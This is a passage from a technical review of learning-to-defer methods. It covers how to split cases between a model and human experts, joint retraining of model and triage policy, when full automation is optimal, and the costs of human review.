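With it, they estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

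A court that assigns judges at random would therefore do better to follow the algorithm, but one that could send cases to its best judges would do better to let those judges decide. Strictly, this is a test of human oversight, since the judges had seen the algorithm's recommendation. The differences in skill were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's estimated performance in the first and second halves of the period, after the researchers allowed for statistical noise.

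Picking out the best judges is harder. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance. The only significant predictor was a background in law enforcement, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. A court would have to rely on track records, but even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, estimates of an individual judge's performance were generally too imprecise to be reliable. Also, 10% of 62 judges is about six people, who could not hear every case.

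### Learning whom to ask

An expert's track record is a single number, but a triage policy can use differences between experts that vary from case to case. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) trained a classifier together with a second model that weights the experts separately for each case. Training shifts weight towards experts who answer correctly. The system can select one expert or a committee, and each member has a separate fee.

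A common later approach treats each expert as an extra category. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories and can defer to three experts has thirteen outputs, and it assigns each photograph to the category or expert with the highest score. Training rewards high scores for the correct category and for every expert who classified the photograph correctly.

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that a system can get worse as it gains experts. The ideal policy can't get worse, since it can ignore the new experts, but in training every correct expert competes with the correct category. Suppose the correct category has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, a gap of 0.85. Training with J experts who are each 80% accurate in effect divides that gap by 1 + 0.8J. The gap falls to 0.47 with one expert and 0.09 with ten, which makes the two categories much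 easier to confuse. In one experiment, they kept adding experts who each specialised in five more kinds of dog, and the whole system's accuracy fell. Their remedy is to reward only one expert per training photograph, the one with the highest current score among those who answered correctly.

The same problem appears with real people's answers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by 2,571 online workers. As the number of workers per photograph rose, accuracy fell from 0.889 to 0.742 under a standard training method but stayed stable under a method that separates the experts' scores from the categories. The experiment is weak evidence about finding skilled individuals, because each "expert" could be a different worker from one photograph to the next.

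Learning whom to ask also takes many expert answers, since standard training needs every expert to answer every training case. The algorithm in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) asks at most one expert per case. It keeps a set of routing rules that still fit the data, picks an expert at random, and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the remaining rules differ about that expert. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% as many expert answers.

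### Experts who tire, change or leave

The best expert to ask may change over the course of a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

Mou and colleagues trained a network that processes cases in order and also receives the result of the expert's most recent checked answer. They compared it with an ordinary deferral system that ignores time, using simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real CIFAR-10H workers. The new network was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate. When they replayed the workers' actual answers, the gains were 0.8, 1.8 and 3.8 points, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from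 learning each worker's usual pattern over a session, since withholding all feedback lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The network also did better on chest X-rays, but in that test the researchers simulated the radiologist and deliberately exaggerated the fatigue.

A system gets feedback on an expert only from the cases it defers to that expert. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it gets no evidence that the radiologist has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the system sometimes act at random. The chance of a random action on case t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half, so it is 10% on the thousandth case and 1% on the millionth.

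They prove that, under certain assumptions, the total excess loss over T cases, compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The guaranteed average excess per case shrinks towards zero, but reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many cases. They also ran a version of the algorithm on 100,000 news articles with three simulated experts. Each expert knew two of four topics, gradually switched topics and was not always available. The experts the algorithm chose remained highly accurate on the articles they received.

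This algorithm sometimes picks a category or an expert at random. This does little harm when the task is sorting news, but on a medical task the system would occasionally issue a random diagnosis. A hospital would have to limit the randomness to the choice of doctor, and even then some patients would go to a doctor whom the system rates as the worse choice.

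## Training the model for only the cases it keeps

So far, we have kept the model fixed and chosen only who answers each case. Retraining the model can lower the loss further. Ordinary training minimizes the model's average loss over all cases, but a hybrid doesn't use the model's answers on deferred cases, so its errors there don't add to the hybrid's loss. A limited model often can't improve on some cases without getting worse on others. If it no longer has to fit the deferred cases, it can fit the rest better.

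For example, suppose a model must predict the same number for every case. Half the cases are in group A, where the outcome is 0, and the other half are in group B, where it is 1. The triage policy can assign cases by group. The experts' expected squared loss is 0.30 on group A and 0.20 on group B.

Under full automation, the model's best answer is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on every case. Experts have a loss of 0.20 on group B, so deferring those cases to them lowers the total to 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.225. The model then handles only group A, where the right answer is always 0. Retraining it to answer 0 lowers the total to 0.10, which accounts for most of the improvement.

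### Propositions 4 and 5

Okati and colleagues give conditions under which retraining helps. Their model m_θ has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇loss lists how quickly the loss rises as each parameter increases. The best model under full automation has parameters θ₀. Its average gradient over all cases is zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would lower the average loss.

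Write π*_θ for the best triage policy for m_θ within the cap on deferrals. Proposition 4 says that if

E[π*_θ₀(x) · ∇loss(m_θ₀(x), y)] ≠ 0

then

L(π*_θ₀, m_θ₀) > min over θ of L(π*_θ, m_θ)

The first line is the average gradient from the deferred cases alone. If it isn't zero, some other model makes a better hybrid than the best automated model does, even when each has its ideal policy. The gradients from the deferred and kept cases add up to zero, so the gradient from the kept cases isn't zero either. Some small change in the parameters then lowers the loss on the kept cases without changing the policy.

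In the example, the slope of (m − y)² at m = 0.5 is +1 for group A and −1 for group B. The two slopes cancel under full automation. Once group B goes to the experts, only the +1 remains, so lowering the model's answer reduces its loss.

Proposition 5 extends this to any model m_θ′, whether or not it is the best automated one. If

E[(1 − π*_θ′(x)) · ∇loss(m_θ′(x), y)] ≠ 0

then m_θ′ is not the best model for a hybrid. This is the average gradient from the kept cases, so Proposition 4 is the special case in which θ′ = θ₀.

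The converse of each proposition is false. A zero gradient on the kept cases shows only that no small change to the model helps under the current policy. A very different model with a different policy may still do much better.

The propositions also lead to no improvement if the model is flexible enough to predict the average outcome for every x. Under squared loss, its gradient is then zero on any set of cases, and no other model could do better on the ones it keeps.

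### The alternating algorithm

The best policy depends on the model and the best model depends on the policy. Okati and colleagues therefore alternate between them:

1. Train the model on every case, as for full automation.
2. For each training case, subtract the human's loss from the model's. If several experts answered, use the average of their losses.
3. Sort the cases from the lowest difference to the highest. With n cases and a cap of b, keep the first (1 − b) · n for the model, or every case on which the model beats the human if that is more. Defer the rest.
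4. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce its loss on the kept cases only.
5. Return to step 2 with the new model, and repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Train a second model to predict from x alone which cases step 3 would defer.

Suppose the differences for five training cases are −0.3, −0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. With no limit on deferrals, the model keeps the first two. If experts can take at most 40% of cases, it also has to keep the third, although an expert would do slightly better on it.

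Step 6 is necessary because steps 2 and 3 use the outcome and the human's answer, which nobody has when a new case arrives. In step 2, averaging the experts' losses rather than their answers includes the variance penalty in the comparison.

Okati and colleagues prove that every round lowers the total loss if the adjustments in step 4 are small enough. Step 3 finds the best division of the cases for the current model, and step 4 then improves the model on its share.

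The comparison in step 2 can be misleading when x does not determine the outcome. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, 70% of them have outcome 0 and 30% have outcome 1, and the experts' loss is 0.20 for either outcome. The best automated prediction for the group is 0.3, with an average loss of 0.21. The loss is 0.09 for patients with outcome 0 and 0.49 for those with outcome 1, so the algorithm keeps the patients with outcome 0, defers the others and retrains the model to predict 0. The training loss falls to 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06.

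No policy can achieve that loss on new patients, because it can't separate people whose records are identical. The true loss is 0.20 if the policy defers them all, and 0.30 if it leaves them all to the retrained model, which is worse than the original 0.21. Averaging the model's loss over similar patients before comparing it with the experts' loss would avoid the mistake.

### The simulation with two curves

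Okati and colleagues tested the algorithm in the simulation described earlier, on 72 points with x drawn evenly from −3 to 3. The outcome followed one of two S-shaped curves,

S_θ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θx))

with θ = 1 for the shallow curve and θ = 5 for the steep one. The model could use any single value of θ. The experts' answers were correct apart from random noise that averaged zero, and the table gives its variance in each region. The last column gives the average squared loss of a model that follows the shallow curve exactly, calculated from the two formulas.

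| Region of x | True curve | Expert variance | Loss of a shallow-curve model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to −1.5 | Shallow | 0.008 | 0 |
| −1.5 to 0 | Steep | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| 0 to 1.5 | Shallow | 0.004 | 0 |
| 1.5 to 3 | Steep | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The regions are equally wide, so the experts' own expected loss is (0.008 + 0.001 + 0.004 + 0.002)/4 = 0.00375. Okati and colleagues report the loss for four combinations of model and policy, with no limit on deferrals.

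| Model | Triage policy | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on every case | None (full automation) | 0.0053 |
| Trained on every case | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
| Retrained under triage | Best for the old model | 0.0031 |
| Retrained under triage | Best for the retrained model | 0.0009 |

The model trained on every case fits a compromise between the two curves, so it is rarely very accurate but never very wrong. The retrained model is very accurate in some regions and has a high loss in the others, where experts take over. Retraining cut the hybrid's loss from 0.0020 to 0.0009.

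The retrained model also needs a new triage policy. With the old policy, the loss was 0.0031, over 50% higher than without retraining, because the policy still left the model some cases it no longer fitted. An organisation that updates its model but not its triage policy could make the same mistake.

The experts' disagreement also determines what the model should learn. If the model follows the shallow curve and experts take the steep regions, the expected loss is (0.001 + 0.002)/4 = 0.00075, close to the reported 0.0009. If the model follows the steep curve and experts take the shallow regions, the expected loss is (0.008 + 0.004)/4 = 0.003, four times as high. The model should therefore specialise in the regions where the experts are noisiest.

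The experts' mean answer is exactly right everywhere, so a planner who scored the experts by that mean would send them every case. The loss would be 0.00375, about four times that of the best hybrid, and the model would have no cases left to learn from.

All four reported losses come from a single sample of 72 points, so they are less precise than they look. The losses for the two matched policies may also be slightly too low. If the policy compared the model with the expert's actual answer at each point, as in step 2, it could select the points on which the expert was lucky.

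### A better hybrid that Proposition 2 misses

Proposition 2 guarantees a gain from deferral if humans beat the best automated model on some set of cases. Deferral can also improve on full automation when humans do worse than that model on every case.

If the experts' loss in the first example were instead 0.30 on both groups, the model trained for full automation would still predict 0.5 and have a loss of 0.25. The experts would do worse than this model on both groups, so deferring any cases to them would raise the total loss. But if the model predicted 0 and the experts took group B, the total loss would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15.

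| Arrangement | Loss on group A | Loss on group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers 0.5 everywhere | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Experts answer everything | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model answers 0.5 on A, experts take B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.275 |
| Model answers 0 on A, experts take B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Experts help here because the model can be trained for only the cases it keeps, instead of compromising across all of them. The hybrid's loss is half the experts' loss, so it beats full automation whenever the experts' loss is below 0.50, twice the automated model's. This holds whether the experts' loss of 0.30 comes from a shared bias or from disagreement. But a pilot study that compared experts with the existing model case by case would find no reason to defer anything.

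Training that starts from full automation can't find this hybrid. The algorithm starts with the answer 0.5, whose loss of 0.25 is lower than the experts' 0.30, so it keeps every case, retrains on all of them and arrives at 0.5 again. Checking Propositions 4 and 5 doesn't reveal the problem, because the gradient is zero on the kept cases and also on the deferred cases, since there are none.

Okati and colleagues do prove a limit on how far the algorithm can end up from the best hybrid when the loss is convex in the parameters. The limit is

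4H²Λ_max / (Λ_min² (1 − b)²)

where H is the steepest possible slope of the loss, and Λ_min and Λ_max are its smallest and largest curvature. In this example, all three equal 2 for answers between 0 and 1. If experts can take half the cases, the limit is 32, although no loss in the example can exceed 1. The theorem is therefore consistent with the algorithm staying at 0.25.

A different starting point solves the problem here. If the model begins with an answer below about 0.452, its loss on group B exceeds 0.30, so the algorithm defers group B and retraining moves the answer to 0. If it begins above about 0.548, the algorithm defers the other group and the answer moves to 1. The total loss is 0.15 in both cases. Running the algorithm from several random starting points and keeping the best result is an easy precaution, though it offers no guarantee for a large network.

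### Tweets and galaxies

Okati and colleagues also tested the algorithm on two real datasets in 2021. One was 24,783 tweets, each labelled by three to five crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other was the 10,000 galaxy images described earlier. They compared the algorithm with three other triage methods and with a model trained for full automation and paired with a learned policy.

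On both collections, their algorithm achieved the lowest error rate of any method, with deferrals capped at 80% for tweets and 60% for galaxies. As training went on, the model's loss fell on the cases it kept and stayed high on those it deferred, as in the simulation. The majority label served as the truth on both collections, which favours the humans.

The algorithm did poorly in a later comparison. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, tested seven methods on 12 tasks, and this algorithm had the lowest or joint-lowest accuracy on nine of them. On the same tweets, it reached 90.6%, compared with 92.6% for simply deferring the cases on which the classifier was least confident. Mozannar and colleagues point out that they gave the algorithm one human answer per case, whereas Okati and colleagues had estimated the probability of each answer from several people. With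 only one answer, step 2 can't distinguish a case that experts usually get right from one that a particular expert got right by luck.

### How much joint training can gain

Joint training chooses the model and the policy together. Staged training first finds the model with the lowest average error and then learns a policy for it, as in the 2019 retinopathy study. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, calculated how much worse staged training can be for yes-or-no questions under 0–1 loss.

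Their answer depends on the VC dimension, a measure of a model class's flexibility. It is the largest number of cases for which some model in the class can produce every possible combination of labels. If the model class has dimension d_M and the policies have dimension d_π, the largest possible gap in error between the two approaches lies between

1/(d_M + 1) and d_π/d_M

This is a worst case over all possible data and experts, assuming unlimited training data. If d_M is 1,000 and d_π is 10, the worst-case gap is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. For very simple models, it can be very large.

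In one example, a model must give every patient the same label, so its model class has dimension 1. In a clinic, 51% of patients are healthy and 49% are ill, and the doctor calls everyone healthy. Staged training picks the label "healthy" because it is right more often. The doctor gives the same label, so deferral changes nothing and the error rate is 49%. Joint training picks "ill" and sends the healthy patients to the doctor, which gives no errors. The gap of 49 percentage points is close to the 50 that the lower bound gives for this model class.

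The clinic's policy has to distinguish healthy patients from ill ones, although the model can't. If the model could use the same features as the policy, it would diagnose every patient correctly without a doctor's help. The constant-answer examples have the same weakness. Joint training helps most when the model is simple compared with the policy, and making the model more flexible may work better than specialising it.

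Joint training also needs data that is harder to collect, because each case must have both the outcome and a human's answer, while the first stage of staged training needs only the outcome. A hospital may have outcomes for 100,000 patients but independent doctors' predictions for only 1,000 of them. Charusaie and colleagues show that staged training can have the better guarantee in such cases, if the model class contains the ideal classifier.

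They illustrated both effects on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was always right on five categories and guessed on the rest. The advantage of joint training shrank as the classifier got larger. When only a small share of the photographs had expert labels, staged training did better. Training the classifier on all the photographs first and then continuing jointly narrowed that gap but did not close it.

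### Why the best pair is hard to find

Training the model and the deferral policy together is computationally hard even when both are very simple. Mozannar and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions in which each divides the cases with a straight boundary. If some straight boundary separates the two answers perfectly, an algorithm can find one quickly when there is no deferral. They proved that with deferral, even when a perfect pair of model and policy exists, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin toss. The result holds unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

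The proof uses an expert who always answers "no". The hybrid then answers "yes" only where the policy keeps the case and the model predicts "yes", which is the overlap of two regions with straight boundaries. Learning such an overlap from examples was already known to be hard.

Exact search is still possible on moderately sized datasets. In one simulation with 1,000 cases, the best possible pair had an error rate of 7.5%. Mozannar and colleagues' exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for a new training loss they designed for larger problems and 21.4% for the best earlier method.

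The new loss gives the system credit if it either predicts the right label or defers a case the human gets right. An earlier loss by Mozannar and Sontag also penalised the model for missing the label on cases it deferred, which discourages the model from specialising. If a perfect pair exists within the chosen classes, minimising the new loss finds one. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) that minimising it over all possible models also leads to the best hybrid when no perfect one exists, a question Mozannar and colleagues had left open. In *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the same three researchers developed losses with similar guarantees for several experts, both for joint training and for a fixed model. These guarantees apply to the minimum of the loss, which ordinary training may never reach.

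On real data, the advantage of joint training has been small. Mozannar and colleagues also tested a staged method that compares the classifier's confidence with the human's predicted accuracy. On their nine tasks with real human answers, it was never more than 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the new loss, and it did better on three. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a simulated expert who was perfect on half the categories, the staged method was 62.1% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the new loss. Real experts rarely have such sharply divided skills. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the staged method first.

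### Machines built for handing over

*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem with the roles reversed, so that a person decides which cases to hand to a machine. The two see different facts about each case. In the main example, the person sees only the row of the grid below and the machine sees only the column. Each number in the grid is the correct answer for one of 16 equally likely cases.

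| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

A machine trained on every case predicts the average of each column: 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its average squared loss is 202, compared with 204 for a person working alone who predicts row averages. If the person keeps row 3, where the answer is always 40, and hands the rest to the machine, the loss falls to 54.5.

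Row 3 still distorts the machine's answers, though the machine no longer receives those cases. Leaving the row out of training changes the answers to about 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0, and the team's loss falls to 5.33, a tenth of what it was. But if the person were away and the machine had to answer every case, the retrained machine would do worse, with a loss of about 268 instead of 202.

One way to design the machine is to retrain it on the cases people hand to it, and to repeat this as their choices change. In this example, that finds the best design after one round. Greenwood and colleagues show that in other cases the process can stop at a worse design, though it often performed well in their simulations. Finding the best design is NP-hard, but they give efficient algorithms for some settings, such as when the person or the machine sees only a few features. Their model assumes that people know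 how well the machine does on each kind of case they can recognise, which new users would not know.

Some recent work on deferral avoids specialisation. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* trains the classifier on every case and estimates each expert's accuracy separately. This protects the classifier from the damage that Liu and colleagues found when many experts compete with the correct category during training. In tests on small pictures of clothing, the method beat a standard joint loss in all 36 matched comparisons. A classifier trained this way still works when no expert is available, but a simple classifier can't improve on the cases it keeps by ignoring the ones it defers.

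Another reason to leave the model alone is that retraining a large modern model can be prohibitively expensive, which is why Soen and colleagues study policies for fixed models. In the grid example, an organisation could reduce its loss from 202 to 54.5 without retraining its machine, by choosing who answers each row, but it could not reach 5.33.

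## When full automation remains optimal

A hybrid can retrain its model for the cases it keeps, which makes it harder to show that full automation is optimal. The best automated model has to do at least as well as every possible hybrid, whatever its policy and whichever model from the class it uses:

min over m in M of L(π₀, m) ≤ L(π, m′) for every π and every m′ in M

A weaker claim is that no policy can improve on the model an organisation already has. This holds whenever humans have no advantage over that model on any case, provided the model is not retrained. In the constant-answer example, experts with a loss of 0.30 did worse than the existing model on every case, but a hybrid with a retrained model beat full automation.

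### A perfect model and experts without private information

Full automation is optimal under any loss function when two conditions hold. The model must give the answer with the lowest expected loss for every x, and the experts must have no private information, so that h and y are independent given x.

The proof uses r(a, x), the expected loss of giving the answer a to a case with features x. An expert's answer is unrelated to the outcome once x is known, so an expert who answers a also has the expected loss r(a, x). The expected loss of deferral is therefore the average of r(a, x) over the answers that experts give. The perfect model's expected loss is the minimum of r(a, x) over all answers, and neither that average nor another model's expected loss can be below the minimum. The perfect model therefore does at least as well on every x as whichever person or model the hybrid would use, and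 averaging over x gives the result.

The proof doesn't depend on how much the experts disagree. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain record are ill. Under 0–1 loss, a perfect model calls them all ill and errs on 30%. If nine in ten experts say "ill" and the rest say "healthy", a randomly chosen expert errs on 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. The experts' error rate would be 70% if they all said "healthy", and would only fall to the model's 30% if they all said "ill".

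Real models are imperfect, but the same proof limits how much a hybrid can improve on them. If the existing model's total loss is 0.048 and the best possible loss given x is 0.045, no hybrid with experts who lack private information can reduce the loss by more than 0.003, even after retraining. However, nobody knows the best possible loss. Training a better model on the same features proves that the old one had room for improvement, but a better one may exist even if nobody has found it.

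The assumption that experts have no private information is also doubtful, since tests have found that emergency doctors do have some. But under squared loss, a little private information is not enough for experts to beat a perfect model. By the earlier covariance rule, full automation remains optimal as long as the covariance between the experts' answers and the outcomes is at most half the variance of those answers for almost every x.

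### Replacing the experts with their average

Full automation can also be optimal with a mediocre model, if the model class is able to imitate the experts. A hybrid already uses one program to compute the policy π(x) and another to compute the prediction m(x). Suppose the organisation adds a third that computes the mean human prediction μ_h(x), and uses its answer wherever the policy would have deferred. The result is a fully automated system:

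m_auto(x) = (1 − π(x)) · m(x) + π(x) · μ_h(x)

On the cases the model kept, nothing changes. On a deferred case, a randomly chosen expert has an expected squared loss of (μ_h − ȳ)² + Var(h|x) + Var(y|x) if experts have no private information. The program that imitates their mean has the same loss without the middle term. Therefore

L(π, m) − L(π₀, m_auto) = E[π(x) · Var(h|x)]

This is the variance penalty from Jensen's inequality, which the organisation now avoids. If M contains such a system for every hybrid, no hybrid can beat the best automated model.

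A program that imitates experts keeps any bias they share. If they all overestimate hospital stays by three days, so does the program. It removes only the part of their error that varies from one answer to the next.

If experts do have private information, the program loses it, because it sees only x. The difference between the two systems becomes

E[π(x) · (Var(h|x) − 2Cov(h, y|x))]

In the coin example, an imitation would always answer 0.5, just like the model, so it would beat an expert who is right 70% of the time but not one who is right 90% of the time.

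The imitation doesn't have to be exact. If it misses μ_h by δ, and experts have no private information, it still beats a random expert when

δ² + 2δ(μ_h − ȳ) < Var(h|x)

If the experts' estimates have a variance of 29 and are three days too high on average, a program that adds another four days does worse than a randomly chosen expert. The program is seven days too high, so its squared error is 49, while the expert's expected squared error is 29 + 9 = 38. A program that falls four days below the experts' mean is only one day too low, so it does better than a perfect imitation.

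Under 0–1 loss, the natural program to build is one that gives the answer most experts would give. It beats a randomly chosen expert on cases where the majority is usually right and does worse on the others.

### Models of judges

Psychologists tried this kind of replacement decades before computer scientists began to study deferral. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analyzed ratings of 861 psychiatric patients from 29 clinical psychologists. The psychologists had used each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire to rate how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses, then checked both the ratings and the equation's predictions against those diagnoses.

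The equations had an average correlation with the diagnoses of 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. In 86% of cases, the equation beat the psychologist it imitated. A standard decomposition from this literature explains the difference:

judge's correlation = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

equation's correlation = G · R_e

R_e measures how well the best linear equation predicts the diagnosis, and R_s measures how closely a psychologist's judgments follow a linear equation of their own. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, and C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. The averages were 0.46 for R_e, 0.77 for R_s, 0.68 for G and 0.08 for C. Replacing the psychologists with their own equations gained about 0.07 from consistency but lost about 0.05 because the psychologists had used the scores in some valid ways that a linear equation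 can't represent.

These comparisons pair each judge with an equation for the same judge, so they leave out differences between judges. An organisation that defers to a random psychologist should compare the typical psychologist, at 0.28, with an equation fitted to the average rating of all 29, at 0.33. The average rating reached 0.35, so the equation did not improve on it. That fits the variance explanation, since averaging 29 ratings had already removed most of the noise.

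The gain is small in terms of squared error. After the best rescaling, a prediction with correlation r leaves a share 1 − r² of the outcome's variance unexplained. That share is 92% for the typical psychologist and 89% for the equation fitted to the average. A simple formula developed from actual diagnoses reached a correlation of 0.44, which leaves 81% unexplained. Goldberg proposed imitation only where nobody has recorded the outcomes.

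Later researchers called the method "bootstrapping", which means something else in statistics. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that it improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, collected results from 259 prediction tasks (249 in the version published in 2008). Judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with the outcome, while the equations' predictions averaged 0.64. The equations' advantage was 0.11 over novices but only 0.01 over experts. C was much higher for experts (0.17) than for novices (0.03), so more is lost when an equation replaces an expert.

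*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) found a similar pattern after excluding studies that gave judges feedback or a chance to learn. Equations did better on 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, with a confidence interval for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. In a smaller set of studies, correcting for measurement error and similar problems raised the overall estimate to 0.23. Both meta-analyses probably overstate the equations' advantage somewhat, because they rely mostly on statistics from the cases used to fit the equations. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases provide a proper test.

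Equations also beat human judges for reasons other than the judges' inconsistency. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) argued that even linear models with random weights predict better than real judges, once someone has coded every predictor to point in the right direction. Random weights can't have captured anyone's skill at weighing evidence. In a graduate admissions example from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee. A model that imitates a committee improves on it much less. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the advantage at 0.06 in a 1971 admissions study by Dawes.

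### Obstacles to imitation

The replacement argument works only if the model class contains a program that can compute μ_h(x), and a limited class may not. In the simulation by Okati and colleagues, the experts' mean answer was exactly right everywhere, so a perfect imitation would have had no loss. But the model could follow only one curve, and the experts' mean followed two. A class flexible enough to imitate these experts could have learned the outcomes directly.

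The program also needs enough expert answers to learn from. For a linear equation with p weights fitted to n answers, estimation error adds roughly Var(h|x) · p/n to the loss when n is much larger than p. With 12 weights and 861 answers, that is about 1.4% of the variance, far less than the saving. Goldberg also fitted equations to small samples and compared them with the psychologists on the remaining patients. Equations fitted to 86 of the 861 patients beat 72% of the psychologists. In a hospital with 200 patients, equations fitted to 33 of them beat 62%, and the average advantage almost disappeared.

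A program that imitates experts can go wrong when the cases change. If it was fitted to radiologists' answers on images from one scanner, it has no examples of how they would read images from a new one. If the new scanner leaves a bright streak on every image, radiologists may soon learn to ignore it, while the program continues to treat it as a sign of disease. The hospital would need radiologists to keep reading some images to check whether the program's answers still match theirs.

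Experts may also use facts that nobody has recorded. The organisation can sometimes record them, but may need a person to do it. In the data collected by Karelaia and Hogarth, equations had an advantage of 0.10 when researchers supplied the values of the predictors and 0.05 when judges had to infer them. If a doctor must rate how unwell a patient looks before an equation can be used, the weighing of evidence is automated but the doctor's time is still needed.

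### Paying for human time

Even experts who reduce the loss may cost more than the reduction is worth. With a fee of c per deferral, a fixed model should keep every case if the human advantage d(x) never exceeds c. The organisation has to express d(x) and c in the same units. In the 90/10 example, humans had an advantage of 0.15 on hard cases. If an error costs £200 and an expert charges £10 a case, the fee is equivalent to a loss of 0.05, so deferring a hard case saves 0.10, or £20. If an error costs only £50, the same fee is equivalent to 0.20, which exceeds the human advantage, and the model should keep every case.

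Deferral may also have fixed costs, such as keeping an expert on call. If each error costs £200, deferring the hard tenth of the cases saves an average of £2 per case over the whole workload. If the on-call service costs £50,000 a year, deferral saves money overall only above 25,000 cases a year. A small clinic might therefore automate everything, while a large hospital with the same model and equally good doctors should not.

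As before, comparing the experts with the existing model isn't enough to show that full automation is optimal. In the constant-answer example where experts have a loss of 0.20 on group B, they beat the existing model there by only 0.05, yet deferral can still be better with a fee of 0.10. If the organisation retrains the model to answer 0 and sends group B to the experts, the total is 0.15 (0.10 in prediction errors plus 0.05 in fees), compared with 0.25 under full automation. The fee would have to exceed 0.30 before full automation became optimal.

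Models cost money too, which can make it better to leave some work to people. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) treat the accuracy of an AI system as something a firm buys. More data, training and model size all bring diminishing returns, so each improvement costs more than the last. A firm should stop improving the system when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the remaining work to people.

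Suppose a clinic would pay £1,000/s to build a model that leaves a share s of the work to people, and £100,000 for people to do all the work. The total cost is lowest, at £20,000, when people do 10% of the work. Reducing their share to 1% would raise the total to £101,000. But if 100 identical clinics split the cost of one model, the best share for people falls to 1%, and each clinic pays £2,000 in total.

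Li and colleagues applied their framework to 420 tasks in the US economy that involve computer vision. They combined government data on jobs and wages with a survey of 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurately each task must be done. Individual firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, and most of the savings came from partial automation. This share rose sharply when they assumed one provider could serve every firm. Firms that adopted such a shared system typically automated all but a small part of the task.

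The 11% depends on current prices and will rise as AI gets cheaper. Li and colleagues also estimate how much human time a system saves by reducing uncertainty, whereas the theory of deferral is about who should answer each case. They argue for partial automation because the last part of the work is expensive to automate, which can be true even if people are no more accurate at it than a better model would be.

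### Not knowing which cases to defer

A hybrid that would perform very well under its ideal deferral policy may still perform worse than full automation if the organisation can't find that policy. With the model held fixed, a policy does harm if its bad deferrals outweigh its good ones.

Mistakes in assigning cases increase the loss more when the model has specialised. In the constant-answer example, experts have a loss of 0.30 in both groups, the model answers 0 and the experts take group B. With a perfect policy, the total loss is 0.15. If the policy misidentifies the group for a share q of the cases in each group, the model has a loss of 1 on every group B case it receives, and the total rises to 0.15 + 0.5q. When q is above 20%, the total exceeds 0.25 and full automation is better.

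Training the model on the cases it will actually receive reduces the loss. Its best answer is then q rather than 0, and the total loss is 0.15 + 0.5q(1 − q). This stays below 0.25 until the policy misclassifies about 28% of cases. A flawed policy therefore doesn't always make full automation better. In the simulation by Okati and colleagues, the retrained model paired with the outdated policy still beat full automation.

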